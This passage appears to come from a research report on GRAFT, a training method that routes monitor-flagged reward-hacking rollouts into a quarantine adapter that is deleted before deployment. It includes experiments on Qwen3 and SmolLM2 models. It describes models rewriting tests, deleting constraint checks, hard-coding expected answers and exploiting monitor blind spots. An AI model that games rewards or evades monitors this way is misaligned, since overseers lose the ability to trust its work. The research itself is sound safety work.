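$$g_Q = \frac1N\Bigl[\sum_{i\in\mathcal U}\hat A_i s_i^Q + 2\cdot\sum_{i\in\mathcal F}\hat A_i s_i^Q\Bigr].$$

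(These formulas leave out GRPO's clipping and its optional KL penalty. The mask applies to those terms too, so a flagged rollout has no influence on $g_S$ through them either.)

After the last step, the developer ablates the quarantine adapter by setting its $W_{\text{down}}$ to zero. Because the adapters are extra neurons, the developer can also merge them into the original MLPs. Ward and colleagues did this in their largest experiment to get a standard Qwen3 model that ordinary serving software could run.

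They used these settings for reinforcement learning:

| Setting | Toy environments | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen3-8B |
| Neurons per adapter in each layer | 16 | 64 |
| Target rollouts per batch | 512 | 1,024 |
| Anchor rollouts per batch | 128 | 64 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 32 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000167 |
| KL penalty | 0.05 | None |
| Training steps | 500 to 2,000 | 200 |

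In Countdown-Code, the monitor flagged every trivial test substitution and nothing else. The training code split each batch of rollouts into four smaller batches and ran a separate update on each.

### The four rollouts again

If the monitor flags the rewritten test in the puzzle with the numbers 44, 19 and 35, the mean of the three unflagged rewards is 1/3. The standard deviation of all four rewards is still 0.5, so the honest answer's advantage is (1 − 1/3)/0.5, or +1.33.

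| Rollout | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GRAFT | Weight for shared adapter | Weight for quarantine adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 + 19 + 35, test untouched | +1 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Test rewritten, flagged | +1 | +1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |
| 44 + 35 − 19, test untouched | −1 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 44 × 19 − 35, test untouched | −1 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

If we ignore the anchor rollouts for now, the updates are

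$$g_S = \tfrac14\bigl(\tfrac43 s^S_{\text{honest}} - \tfrac23 s^S_{\text{wrong 1}} - \tfrac23 s^S_{\text{wrong 2}}\bigr),$$

$$g_Q = \tfrac14\bigl(\tfrac43 s^Q_{\text{honest}} + \tfrac83 s^Q_{\text{hack}} - \tfrac23 s^Q_{\text{wrong 1}} - \tfrac23 s^Q_{\text{wrong 2}}\bigr).$$

The hack and the honest answer still have the same advantage. The shared adapter learns only from the comparison between the honest answer and the two wrong ones, while the quarantine adapter learns both the hack and the arithmetic. If the monitor misses the hack, the advantages return to ±1 and both adapters learn the hack along with the arithmetic.

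### Doubling the quarantine gradient

An ordinary rollout updates both adapters. If the adapters are the same size, blocking the update to one of them removes about half of the rollout's effect on the model. Without a correction, a detectable hack would become more likely only about half as fast as an undetectable one with the same reward, and the monitor would, as Ward and colleagues put it, act indirectly as a reward signal. Doubling the flagged rollout's gradient in the quarantine adapter restores the missing half.

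The factor of two is exact only while both adapters respond equally to the hack. Under plain gradient ascent, a small update raises a rollout's log-probability in proportion to the squared length of its gradient. At first, each adapter accounts for about half of that squared length. If the quarantine specialises in hacking and comes to account for 80%, doubling its update raises the flagged hack's log-probability by 1.6 times the ordinary amount. This error reinforces detectable hacks more than undetectable ones, which is presumably safer than the reverse.

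### Leaving flagged rollouts out of the baseline

Hacks tend to earn high rewards, so they raise the group's mean. In the four-rollout example, the ordinary advantages sum to zero, but masking the hack leaves the shared adapter with +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1. On balance, training would make the shared adapter less likely to produce the unflagged answers and whatever they have in common, such as valid JSON. Ward and colleagues found that such a negative average made the deployed configuration less stable.

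The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making unflagged answers less likely makes flagged ones more likely. The shared adapter would therefore move towards the hack even though the mask blocks the hack's own gradient.

A simplified calculation shows how large this leak is. Treat rewriting the test as a single choice that the model makes with a probability of 1/4, and suppose that each adapter contributes its own number to the model's score for that choice. The gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to that number is 0.75 for the hack and −0.25 for each of the other three. Multiplying by the weights above and averaging over the four rollouts gives the push towards hacking:

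| Version | Shared adapter | Quarantine adapter | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mask only | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Mask and doubling | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Mask, doubling and new baseline | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Doubling restores the combined push to its ordinary value, and the new baseline moves the remaining 0.06 into the quarantine. Ward and colleagues justify the change by noting that, in policy gradients generally, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not alter the average update. With a mask, the average update to the two adapters combined stays the same, but its division between them changes.

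It holds only approximately in practice. GRAFT compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts in its group. An unflagged rollout's own reward is part of that mean, which shrinks its advantage, but a flagged rollout's reward is not. If a group has only one unflagged rollout, that rollout's advantage is always zero. When the monitor flags 90% of rollouts, about half of all groups of 16 contain at most one unflagged rollout, and the shared adapter learns nothing from those groups. The correction therefore can't create a learning signal when hacks have replaced nearly all honest attempts.

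The standard deviation still includes flagged rewards. If it didn't, a group in which every honest attempt failed would have a standard deviation of zero, and dividing by $\epsilon$ would give its flagged hacks very large advantages.

### Estimating Adam's scale from the unrouted gradient

Adam's division by each gradient entry's typical size would undo much of what the coefficients of zero and two are for.

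Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the rollouts, and each rollout would contribute a gradient of 1 without routing. After routing, the shared adapter's average gradient is 0.1 and the quarantine adapter's is 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9. Ordinary Adam would soon divide the first by 0.1 and the second by 1.9, so both adapters would take full-sized steps. The shared adapter would then learn from the unflagged rollouts, including any hacks the monitor missed, ten times as fast as intended.

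GRAFT avoids this by computing two gradients for each adapter $X$. One is the routed gradient $g_X$, and the other is an unrouted gradient $\bar g_X$ in which every coefficient is 1. As usual, the step is roughly $m_X/\sqrt{v_X}$, where $m_X$ is a running average of the routed gradient. The change is in $v_X$, which now averages the square of the unrouted one:

$$v_X^{\text{new}} = \beta\,v_X^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar g_X^{\,2}.$$

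The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight in this average. In the example, the shared adapter's step is now 0.1 times the normal size and the quarantine's is 1.9 times.

The training code must therefore compute the gradient that the flagged hacks would have given the shared adapter, even though it never applies that gradient. The hacks affect the shared adapter only by making its steps smaller, especially for the parameters they would have changed most, and cannot determine whether a parameter goes up or down.

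Anchor rollouts need similar treatment because they never update the quarantine. GRAFT averages the quarantine's unrouted gradient over only the target rollouts. The anchors count as zeros in $g_Q$, and if they also counted as zeros in this average, Adam would cancel their effect on the size of the quarantine's steps.

A simple implementation keeps the flagged, unflagged and anchor gradients apart by running each kind of rollout through the model separately. Ward and colleagues instead wrote custom code that handles the rollouts in parallel. They estimate that an update with this code takes about as much computation as ordinary training with the same number of adapter parameters.

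### Anchor updates

The model generates every target rollout with both adapters on. Updates from these rollouts don't require the shared adapter to work by itself, although it will have to after deployment.

If a legitimate skill needs a strength of 1 and the shared and quarantine adapters each supply 0.5, the combined model makes no errors, so training changes neither adapter. Deleting the quarantine adapter would then halve the skill. An anchor rollout reveals this shortfall before the deletion because it runs with the quarantine adapter off. The strength is only 0.5, so the update raises the shared adapter's contribution. The combined strength is then too high, so target updates lower both contributions. If both kinds of update continue, they settle only when the shared adapter supplies 1 and the quarantine adapter supplies 0.

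SGTM and GRAM also did some of their training on the shared parameters alone, but they used fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the anchor rollouts itself. GRAFT samples them from the shared adapter alone, scores them with the anchor environment's reward, and updates only the shared adapter. Without any target rollouts, the algorithm is ordinary GRPO in the anchor environment.

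For Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used medium and hard LeetCode problems without the loophole as anchors. These problems involve Python but not the number puzzle, so they can protect general abilities such as writing working code, but they give the shared adapter no direct practice at finding the right expression. If the quarantine has taken over part of the arithmetic, these anchors will help the shared adapter recover it only to the extent that the two tasks use the same skills.

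The anchor environment should give no reward for hacking, because the shared adapter learns from anchor rollouts with no quarantine to divert the update. Such an environment may be hard to obtain, so Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that someone can check thoroughly. Leaving out the anchors made no significant difference in Countdown-Code but severely damaged task performance in some of the toy environments.

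### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalties can leave a monitor that was useful early in training unable to detect hacks. In standard GRAFT, the monitor never changes a target rollout's reward, so a hack receives the same reward whether or not the monitor detects it.

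The monitor does still affect the advantages through the new baseline. Take the earlier group with one honest success, one flagged hack, one missed hack and one honest failure:

| Rollout | Advantage | Weight for shared adapter | Weight for quarantine adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Flagged hack | +0.77 | 0 | +1.54 |
| Missed hack | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
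| Honest failure | −1.54 | −1.54 | −1.54 |

The flagged hack and the missed hack each have a total weight of 1.54 across the two adapters, so the combined model gains nothing by switching from one to the other. With a penalty, the flagged hack had an advantage of −1 and the missed hack had an advantage of +1.

But the missed hack gets more weight in the shared adapter than in ordinary GRPO, where its advantage was +0.58. The shared adapter's weights are proportional to those a filter would give (+0.71, +0.71 and −1.41), so for a given batch, GRAFT keeps no more out of the shared parameters than a filter would.

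A filter never reinforces detectable hacks, so a hack the detector misses can give the model a new way to earn a high reward. With GRAFT, the combined model can learn the detectable hacks and already earn that reward, so it has less to gain from finding others. An active quarantine can also shrink the gradient from a missed hack, as in the toy model of absorption. If the missed hack has little in common with the flagged ones, neither effect offers much protection once the model starts to produce it.

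### Penalised anchors in the toy environments

In their toy environments, Ward and colleagues found it hard to design anchor tasks that differed from the target task but were close enough to help with it, so they used the target environment for both. Because that environment rewards hacking, they subtracted 2 from the reward of any anchor rollout that the monitor flagged. They left the rewards of the target rollouts unchanged.

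One environment asks simple questions such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer earns 1.0, and on questions about colour each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1. The monitor flags every word except "indeed". The rewards for three correct answers are:

| Answer | Target rollout | Anchor rollout |
|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "A banana is actually yellow." | 1.1 | −0.9 |
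| "A banana is indeed yellow." | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The anchor updates now train the shared adapter directly on the task. But the undetectable hack earns the highest reward in these updates, just as it does in training with a penalty. The updates can reinforce this hack because the model used "indeed" without any of the flagged words in about 6% of its answers before training.

Only a fifth of the rollouts in each batch are anchors, so the shared adapter is exposed to this flawed reward much less than it would be in a run that penalised every flagged rollout. A developer can adjust this share, and with no target rollouts the variant becomes ordinary GRPO with a penalty. A developer with several monitors could also use some for penalties and others for routing.

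### The supervised version

GRAFT also works with a fixed dataset, where it needs no rollouts or advantages and uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Ward and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-32B on Terminal Wrench, a collection of multi-step coding attempts by other models. Half of the training examples contained reward hacking, and they labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled hacks updated only the quarantine adapter, with a doubled gradient. A random 1% of the remaining data served as anchors, which ran with the quarantine off and updated only the shared adapter. Everything else, including unlabelled hacks, updated both adapters. Hacks made up about 44% of the unlabelled data and presumably about the same share of the anchors. Ward and colleagues consider a small number of hacks among the anchors acceptable in supervised training, because a model that starts to learn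 a hack cannot add more examples of it to a fixed dataset.

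## October 2026: what GRAFT removed, what it cost and where it failed

In their main test of GRAFT, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles from Countdown-Code. They used a monitor that flagged trivial tests but missed deleted constraint checks and altered puzzles. They also tested GRAFT on a much smaller model in six toy environments, and on a larger model that learned from recorded transcripts.

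### Number puzzles with one detectable hack

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same o4-mini solutions that Countdown-Code used. The fine-tuned model hacked in 4.7% of its answers. It replaced the test in 2.0%, deleted the constraint check in 1.6%, changed the puzzle in 0.8% and did something else in 0.4%. To measure skill separately from cheating, they used a version of the puzzles without the two files, so the model had nothing to tamper with.

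Under ordinary GRPO, the model learned to replace the test in most of its answers. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average success rate on the clean puzzles fell far below its starting level. A penalty on flagged rollouts eliminated trivial tests, but the model then learned to delete the constraint check in about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

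A developer with only this monitor could easily have deployed the penalised model. Ward and colleagues scored each trained model by its training reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks, which a developer could calculate without a perfect check. Excluding GRAFT, the best-scoring model came from a penalty run and hacked in 28% of answers.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts while both adapters were on. Deleting the quarantine adapter removed nearly all of this:

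| Model | Hack rate | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GRAFT without anchors, after ablation | 0.4% | 77.8% |
| Two adapters without routing, after ablation | About 22% | About the same as GRAFT |

The GRAFT figures are averages over eight runs, or three for the version without anchors. (Ward and colleagues put the improvement in skill at roughly 16 percentage points in one place, although these averages imply 19.)

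The last row matters most for judging whether routing had an effect. Those runs trained the same two adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, a control missing from wassname's experiments with starting values. The resulting model was as skilled as GRAFT's but still hacked in more than a fifth of answers, so deleting half of the new parameters cannot explain GRAFT's low hack rate.

The comparison with the penalty is less tightly controlled. Ward and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate using only what a developer could observe, and chose a rate three times as high for the penalty as for GRAFT. That is a fair imitation of practice, but at a lower learning rate the model trained with the penalty might have found the undetected hack later.

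Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and they left the model less skilled than GRAFT did. Training on the LeetCode anchors alone did not teach the model to hack, but it improved puzzle-solving only slightly, so most of GRAFT's gain came from training on the puzzles.

#### The missed hacks never took off

The experiment was designed to test a monitor with a blind spot, but the combined model never learned the hacks in that blind spot, though it had the chance. At the starting rates, about 25 of the 1,024 target rollouts in the first batch would have deleted the constraint check or changed the puzzle, and each successful one earned full reward. In the penalty runs, deleting the constraint check rose from a similar starting rate to 26%. With GRAFT, neither hack rose above its starting rate, before or after ablation.

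This is a good outcome for a developer. But it doesn't show what ablation would have done if the model had kept producing undetected hacks, because almost all of the hacking that ablation removed was the kind the monitor could detect.

#### When half of the puzzles cannot be hacked

GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting also depended on every puzzle having a loophole. In a second version, half of the prompts told the model that the test was read-only and that only its expression counted. The reward function enforced this, so the model could keep learning arithmetic on those prompts even if it hacked all the others.

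All the methods now reached roughly the same skill. On hacking, GRAFT only matched inoculation prompting but still beat the other baselines. Real training runs usually mix many tasks, and presumably some have no loophole the model can find, so this version may be more realistic. Inoculation prompting is much simpler to implement, but the developer must know enough about the hack to write a prompt that elicits it. Several of the candidate prompts explicitly described rewriting the test.

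### Other coding tasks

To see what the adapters had learned more generally, Ward and colleagues gave the trained models two other sets of Python problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They presented these much like the puzzles, with a solution file and a test file that the model could edit.

| Model | HumanEval hacks | HumanEval score | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 61% | 12% | 29% |
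| Ordinary GRPO | 29% | 45% | 63% | 20% |
| Penalty | 7% | 71% | 39% | 26% |
| GRAFT, before ablation | 9% | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 1% | 69% | 10% | 31% |
| LeetCode anchors only | 1% | 75% | 9% | 46% |

The quarantine adapter had learned more than how to replace a test. On LeetCode, the combined model mostly cheated by writing the visible test's expected answer into its solution. It could not have learned this from the puzzles, because each puzzle is a single problem with no hidden tests. Removing the quarantine adapter returned the cheating rate to about its starting level. The penalised models cheated on LeetCode about as often as GRAFT's combined model, so the cheating they had learned that the monitor did not detect also spread to a new task, and they had no quarantine adapter to remove.

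The last row shows that training only on the loophole-free LeetCode anchors gave better scores than GRAFT on both tasks, with no more hacking. The higher LeetCode score is unsurprising because those models had practised LeetCode problems, but they also did better on HumanEval. A developer who has a clean environment close to the real goal may be better off training on it directly. GRAFT is useful when the clean environment teaches too little of the target skill, as it did for the puzzles.

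How far the cheating spread also depended on the prompt format. Ward and colleagues tried five more formats that looked less like the puzzles. In one, where the combined model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them, it still hard-coded answers about 41% of the time, against 12% for the starting model. In the other four, its hack rate was within about two points of the starting model's, and ablation lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so the quarantine was contributing useful skill and almost no hacking.

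### Six toy environments

The toy environments are a harder test of the blind spot, because in some of them the combined model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. They use SmolLM2-135M, which has 135 million parameters. In each environment, a superficial feature of the prompt determines whether hacking is rewarded, and it is rewarded on half of the prompts.

| Environment | Task | Hack | What the monitor misses |
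|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat a phrase exactly once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Addition | Add two three-digit numbers, or check a sum | Insert "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Any of these words except "indeed" |
| Sorting | Sort a short list of numbers | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between the numbers |
| Objects | Answer questions about household objects | Insert the same four words | "Indeed" by itself |
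| Cities | Name a city's country, or check a claim about it | Insert the same four words | Any of these words except "indeed" |
| Personas | Answer questions about objects in a given tone | Insert flattering words | Flattery without the word "beautiful" |

The model trained with no intervention learned both detectable and undetectable reward hacks, as did the model with two adapters and no routing. Penalties and filters suppressed the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT's combined model hacked freely and showed no sign of avoiding the monitor. After ablation, it hacked less than any baseline in every environment, and it was better at the task than the untrained model.

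Ward and colleagues adjusted the environments until ordinary training led mostly to the detectable hack and a penalty failed to stop the undetectable one. This favours GRAFT because it excludes cases where the monitor misses the hack that the model would naturally prefer. However, the researchers did not choose the split between detectable and undetectable hacks based on GRAFT's performance.

The undetectable forms are also very similar to the detectable ones. A model that has learned to say "actually" for extra reward has almost learned to say "indeed", and copying a list with commas is nearly the same as copying it without them. A quarantine adapter that has learned one form is likely to contribute to the other. Deleting a constraint and replacing a whole test have less in common, but those two hacks never competed with each other in the Qwen3-8B runs.

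#### Swapping the blind spot

Ward and colleagues also swapped the detectable and undetectable forms of the hack in three environments, so that the more natural form was undetectable. GRAFT still brought hacking close to zero in the cities and personas environments, but in the addition environment the ablated model hacked about 60% of the time.

They attribute the two successes to the monitor still being able to flag a substantial fraction of the hacks. The starting rates are partly consistent with this. Before training, 14.7% of answers to the addition prompts contained a hack, but only 2.8% contained one without the word "indeed". The monitor might therefore have missed as many as four in five hacks after the swap.

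That cannot be the whole reason, because GRAFT worked in the objects environment, which began with similar proportions. There the monitor missed 6.4 of the 8.0 percentage points of hacking. The proportion that matters is probably the one that develops during training, which depends on the words the model comes to prefer. The penalised anchors could also have contributed, because they directly reward the shared adapter for any hack that the monitor misses.

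#### Monitors that miss most of what they can see

In another set of runs, the monitor kept its blind spot and flagged each detectable hack with a probability of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%. At every level, GRAFT's ablated models hacked less than models trained with a penalty. Even at 10%, their hack rate in many environments was well below that of ordinary training. However, GRAFT often did worse at the task itself.

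The penalty was a weak baseline at the lowest setting, where the monitor caught only a tenth of detectable hacks. Because the penalty stayed fixed at 2.0, it reduced the reward for a detectable hack by only 0.2 on average, while flattery could earn up to 0.9 and repetition up to 1.0. A penalty of more than 10 would have deterred even those hacks, but it would not have affected the forms that the monitor never flags.

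#### Anchors without a penalty

In a separate comparison, Ward and colleagues used the unhackable half of each environment's prompts as anchors, so GRAFT used no penalty. The ablated models did not hack even with 16 target rollouts for every anchor rollout. The penalty baseline did not eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of its training used the unhackable prompts.

So the shared adapter can be part of a model that hacks a great deal without learning to hack. It is less clear whether the hackable rollouts taught it anything useful. Training on the unhackable prompts alone often gave better task performance, although GRAFT needed fewer of those prompts to reach its final level.

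### Learning from transcripts that contain hacks

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the Terminal Wrench transcripts without reinforcement learning, with labels on a random fifth of the hacks. They then tested each model on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders, using another language model to judge whether a solution was a hack.

Ward and colleagues ran the test with and without a prompt that tells the model to act as a security tester and find a way past the grader instead of solving the task properly. The dataset's creators had used this prompt to produce the hacking transcripts, but Ward and colleagues removed it from the training data.

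| Model | Approximate hack rate with the prompt |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered data | 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, after ablation | 80% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 0% |

GRAFT's model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The experimenters read its transcripts and found only honest attempts. It had no hacks in 99 attempts, but the true hack rate could still be as high as about 3%, and each method had only one training run.

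GRAFT did better than perfect filtering, which is odd because perfect filtering removes every hack from this training data. One possible explanation is that the shared adapter learned to counteract the quarantine. More than half of the unlabelled transcripts were honest. On those, a quarantine that makes hacking likely causes prediction errors, and the shared adapter can reduce them by making hacking less likely. When the quarantine is removed, nothing offsets the shared adapter's effect. If this explanation is right, the shared parameters do encode something about hacking, but it makes the model less likely to hack.

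A hack rate of zero is not obviously desirable here either, because the prompt asks for a hack. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that GRAFT's model therefore disobeyed its user on every task. A company looking for flaws in its own graders would prefer a model that complied.

The results without the prompt are not very informative, because every method except ordinary training and removing only the labelled hacks had a hack rate below about 5%. Training two adapters without routing and deleting one was among the methods below that level, and it solved more tasks than GRAFT, but its hack rate was 80% with the prompt. Deleting an arbitrary adapter had evidently made the hacking dormant without removing it, which an evaluation with ordinary prompts would not have revealed.

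#### The comparison with a frozen adapter

For one baseline, an inoculation adapter, Ward and colleagues trained the quarantine adapter on the labelled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the shared adapter on everything else. GRAFT outperformed this baseline, which suggests that letting the quarantine adapter keep learning helps.

The baseline may not show inoculation adapters at their best, though. Hacking transcripts also contain a lot of ordinary work, such as reading files and running commands. An adapter trained on them would learn some of that work too, leaving the shared adapter less to learn before ablation. Riché and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they applied their method to a model with no instruction training. They trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and attached it while the inoculation adapter learned the undesired trait, so that the inoculation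 adapter would not have to learn both. Ward and colleagues' baseline also lacked the gates that improved retention of desired traits in Riché and colleagues' experiments.

### Why undetected hacks might stay out

The shared adapter learns little from missed hacks, even though they earn full reward and update both adapters, so the mask can't be the reason. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms, which they call preempting exploration, inoculation and absorption.

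#### Preempting exploration

If the model already gets full reward from a detectable hack, switching to another hack can't increase its reward. Undetected hacks then stay rare, so the shared adapter has few chances to learn them. This fits the Qwen3-8B runs, in which the undetected kinds never spread.

Ward and colleagues describe the effect as a lower advantage for undetected hacks, but GRAFT's baseline can raise that advantage. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains 12 flagged hacks, one missed hack and three honest failures. In ordinary GRPO, the missed hack would have an advantage of 0.48, because most of the group earned the reward. GRAFT leaves the flagged hacks out of the average reward, which raises the missed hack's advantage to 1.92.

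The combined model is still pushed no harder towards the missed hack than in ordinary GRPO. If we treat each kind of answer as a single choice, as in the earlier calculation, the group pushes the shared adapter towards the missed hack by 0.12 and the quarantine adapter away from it by 0.06. The net push is 0.06, the same as in ordinary GRPO. But ablating the quarantine adapter removes its opposing push and leaves the 0.12. Preemption therefore protects the deployed model only by keeping missed hacks rare.

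Preemption cannot explain everything either. In the supervised experiment, the data is fixed, so the model cannot affect how many hacks the data contains. In some of the toy environments, the combined model sampled undetectable hacks throughout training, yet the ablated model did not hack.

#### Inoculation

The second possibility is that the quarantine also makes undetected hacks likely, so each one produces a smaller update. This requires the quarantine to learn something general about cheating. The hard-coded answers on LeetCode are evidence that it can, at least when the new task looks similar to the old one.

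Riché and colleagues found that attaching a frozen adapter lowered the model's initial loss on the task data, as expected if the adapter already accounts for part of what the data would teach. However, GRAFT did better in the supervised test, which suggests that a frozen adapter accounts for only a limited part of it.

#### Absorption

The third possibility is absorption, in which an undetected hack strengthens features that already exist in the quarantine, so the shared adapter receives a smaller share of the update. Shilov and colleagues found signs of this in pretraining, where unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in exploratory runs in the toy environments. Gradient norms, which measure the size of the update each adapter would receive, did not differ strongly between the adapters, and they call their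 evidence for absorption weak.

The runs with unreliable monitors provide some indirect support for inoculation or absorption. When the monitor flags one detectable hack in ten, the other nine update both adapters. Counting the doubled gradient for the flagged one, the quarantine receives 11 units of hacking gradient for every 9 that reach the shared adapter. If nothing amplified that small difference, ablation would remove only a little more than half of what training had taught. A much larger drop implies that the quarantine's early lead grows. (The penalised anchors might account for part of the drop, since they continue to discourage some hacks in the shared adapter.)

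A more direct test would keep the quarantine active but let only flagged rollouts update it. Missed hacks could then no longer strengthen the quarantine, which would rule out absorption, but the quarantine could still make those hacks more likely and so shrink their updates. If GRAFT worked equally well under this restriction, inoculation would be the better explanation. The frozen-adapter baseline is similar, but it also stops the quarantine from learning from flagged hacks as training continues.

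### The cost in skill

GRAFT often left the toy models less skilled than a penalty did. The worst case was in a variant of the sorting environment. In the standard version, prompts where copying the list earned nothing included an instruction about output format, so the model could tell them apart from prompts where copying was rewarded. Ward and colleagues removed the instruction and left only a subtle cue, which was that the largest number came first. The model never learned to use this cue and copied the list on every prompt, so no rollout contained a sorted list for training to reinforce.

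GRAFT can't fix this because it deliberately leaves the reward unchanged. Penalties did slightly better, since they reduced the reward for copying and so encouraged the model to try sorting. Preempting exploration therefore has a downside, because a model that settles on a detectable hack stops exploring other hacks but may also stop attempting honest solutions. The Qwen3-8B runs avoided this partly because the combined model hacked in at most 38% of rollouts, which left plenty of honest attempts to learn from.

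Ablating the quarantine also removes some skill. In the toy environments, anchor updates were needed to limit this loss. Without them, performance after ablation fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third. The Countdown-Code runs did about as well without anchor updates, but they lasted only 200 steps, and Ward and colleagues suspect that longer runs would need them.

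GRAFT can also require longer training. In some of the toy environments, the hack rate with the quarantine off began to fall only after the combined model's reward had levelled off. Developers normally stop training at that point, so they might deploy a model that still hacks. To check for this, they would have to switch the quarantine off during the run and look for hacks that the monitor cannot detect, which in practice means reading samples by hand.

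### Conditions nobody has tested

Hu and colleagues say in their summary that the experiments were limited to small models and simple monitors. All of the reinforcement-learning runs flagged hacks with fixed rules, such as a search for a particular word. A company would more likely use a language model as the judge. Its blind spots would be less clearly defined, and it would sometimes flag honest work. GRAFT gives the combined model no reward for evading such a judge, but it is unknown whether the judge would stay accurate throughout a run. The tests of weaker monitors varied how many hacks the monitor missed, not how many honest answers it flagged by mistake.

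The experiments also didn't include multi-turn reinforcement learning, which is used to train coding agents. In a long task, a single flagged action could send dozens of legitimate steps to the quarantine, because the mask applies to the whole rollout. The only multi-turn evidence comes from the supervised experiment, where the labelled hacks were a random sample rather than the ones a real monitor would catch. Ward and colleagues selected environments in which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often a developer would face that problem.

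The largest gap is that Ward and colleagues report no retraining test of how much hacking remains in the shared parameters. Shilov and colleagues ran the equivalent test for knowledge. They retrained their ablated models on the removed subject, and the knowledge returned about as slowly as in models trained on filtered data. Countdown-Code would suit a test for hacking well, because the version without files can produce the comparison model, one that is good at the puzzles and has never been rewarded for cheating.

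## October 2026: why two LoRA adapters on one matrix separate poorly

GRAFT puts its shared and quarantine parameters in extra MLP neurons, although LoRA adapters are more common. Ward and colleagues also tried pairs of LoRA adapters and found that these localised behaviour less well, but they give no numbers for those runs.

A proposed explanation for the poor separation is that two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add up to a single change in that matrix. If this is right, the problem also affects other methods that split training between two LoRA adapters.

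### One gradient for both adapters

Let the combined change be $\Delta W = B_S A_S + B_Q A_Q$, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. By the chain rule, for either adapter $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_i} = G A_i^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i} = B_i^\top G .$$

Both adapters therefore learn from the same $G$. Their updates can differ only because $A_S$ differs from $A_Q$ and $B_S$ from $B_Q$.

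Ward and colleagues consider a limiting case in which each product $B_iA_i$ is a free matrix $\Delta_i$, with no restriction on its rank. The gradient for each is then exactly $G$, whatever the two matrices contain. Suppose that, under plain gradient descent without anchors, unflagged rollouts change each matrix by a total of $U$, and flagged rollouts change the quarantine by a total of $R$. Training ends with

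$$\Delta_S = U, \qquad \Delta_Q = U + R .$$

Deleting the quarantine leaves $W + U$, which contains half of the change that the unflagged rollouts made, so it keeps half of the honest skill and half of every missed hack. Absorption is impossible here because nothing the quarantine has learned can increase its share of an update. Inoculation could still shrink the updates to both matrices.

Real LoRA adapters have more freedom. A small step of size $\eta$ changes an adapter's product by approximately

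$$-\eta\,\bigl(G A_i^\top A_i + B_i B_i^\top G\bigr),$$

so each adapter's own values affect what it learns. A full-rank adapter can still come close to the limiting case. If the rows of $A_i$ are perpendicular and have length one, $A_i^\top A_i$ is the identity matrix, and while $B_i$ is near zero the change is just $-\eta G$. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the effect to build up at low rank and give the two adapters similar representations.

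### A low-rank example

LoRA normally starts with $B_i$ at zero. One training step on an input $x$ then changes the adapter's output on that input by

$$-\eta\,\delta\,\lVert A_i x\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. This follows from a result that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*: LoRA's first step equals the step that full fine-tuning would take, multiplied by $A^\top A$.

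Take $x = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one. Let the shared adapter use only the first two coordinates and the quarantine only the last two:

$$A_S = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_Q = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $A_S x = (0.6, 0)$ and $A_Q x = (0.8, 0)$, with squared lengths of 0.36 and 0.64. The shared adapter accounts for 36% of the change in output and the quarantine for 64%. If $x$ comes from a missed hack, deleting the quarantine leaves 36% of this step's change in output.

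Because the subspaces are perpendicular, training on $(1,0,0,0)$ changes only the shared adapter's output, and training on $(0,0,1,0)$ changes only the quarantine adapter's. If hacks and honest answers used different coordinates, the adapters would separate them without a monitor. But rewriting a test and solving the task honestly both involve writing Python and returning two valid files. Training on a hack whose features fall in both subspaces still changes the shared adapter unless a mask blocks the update.

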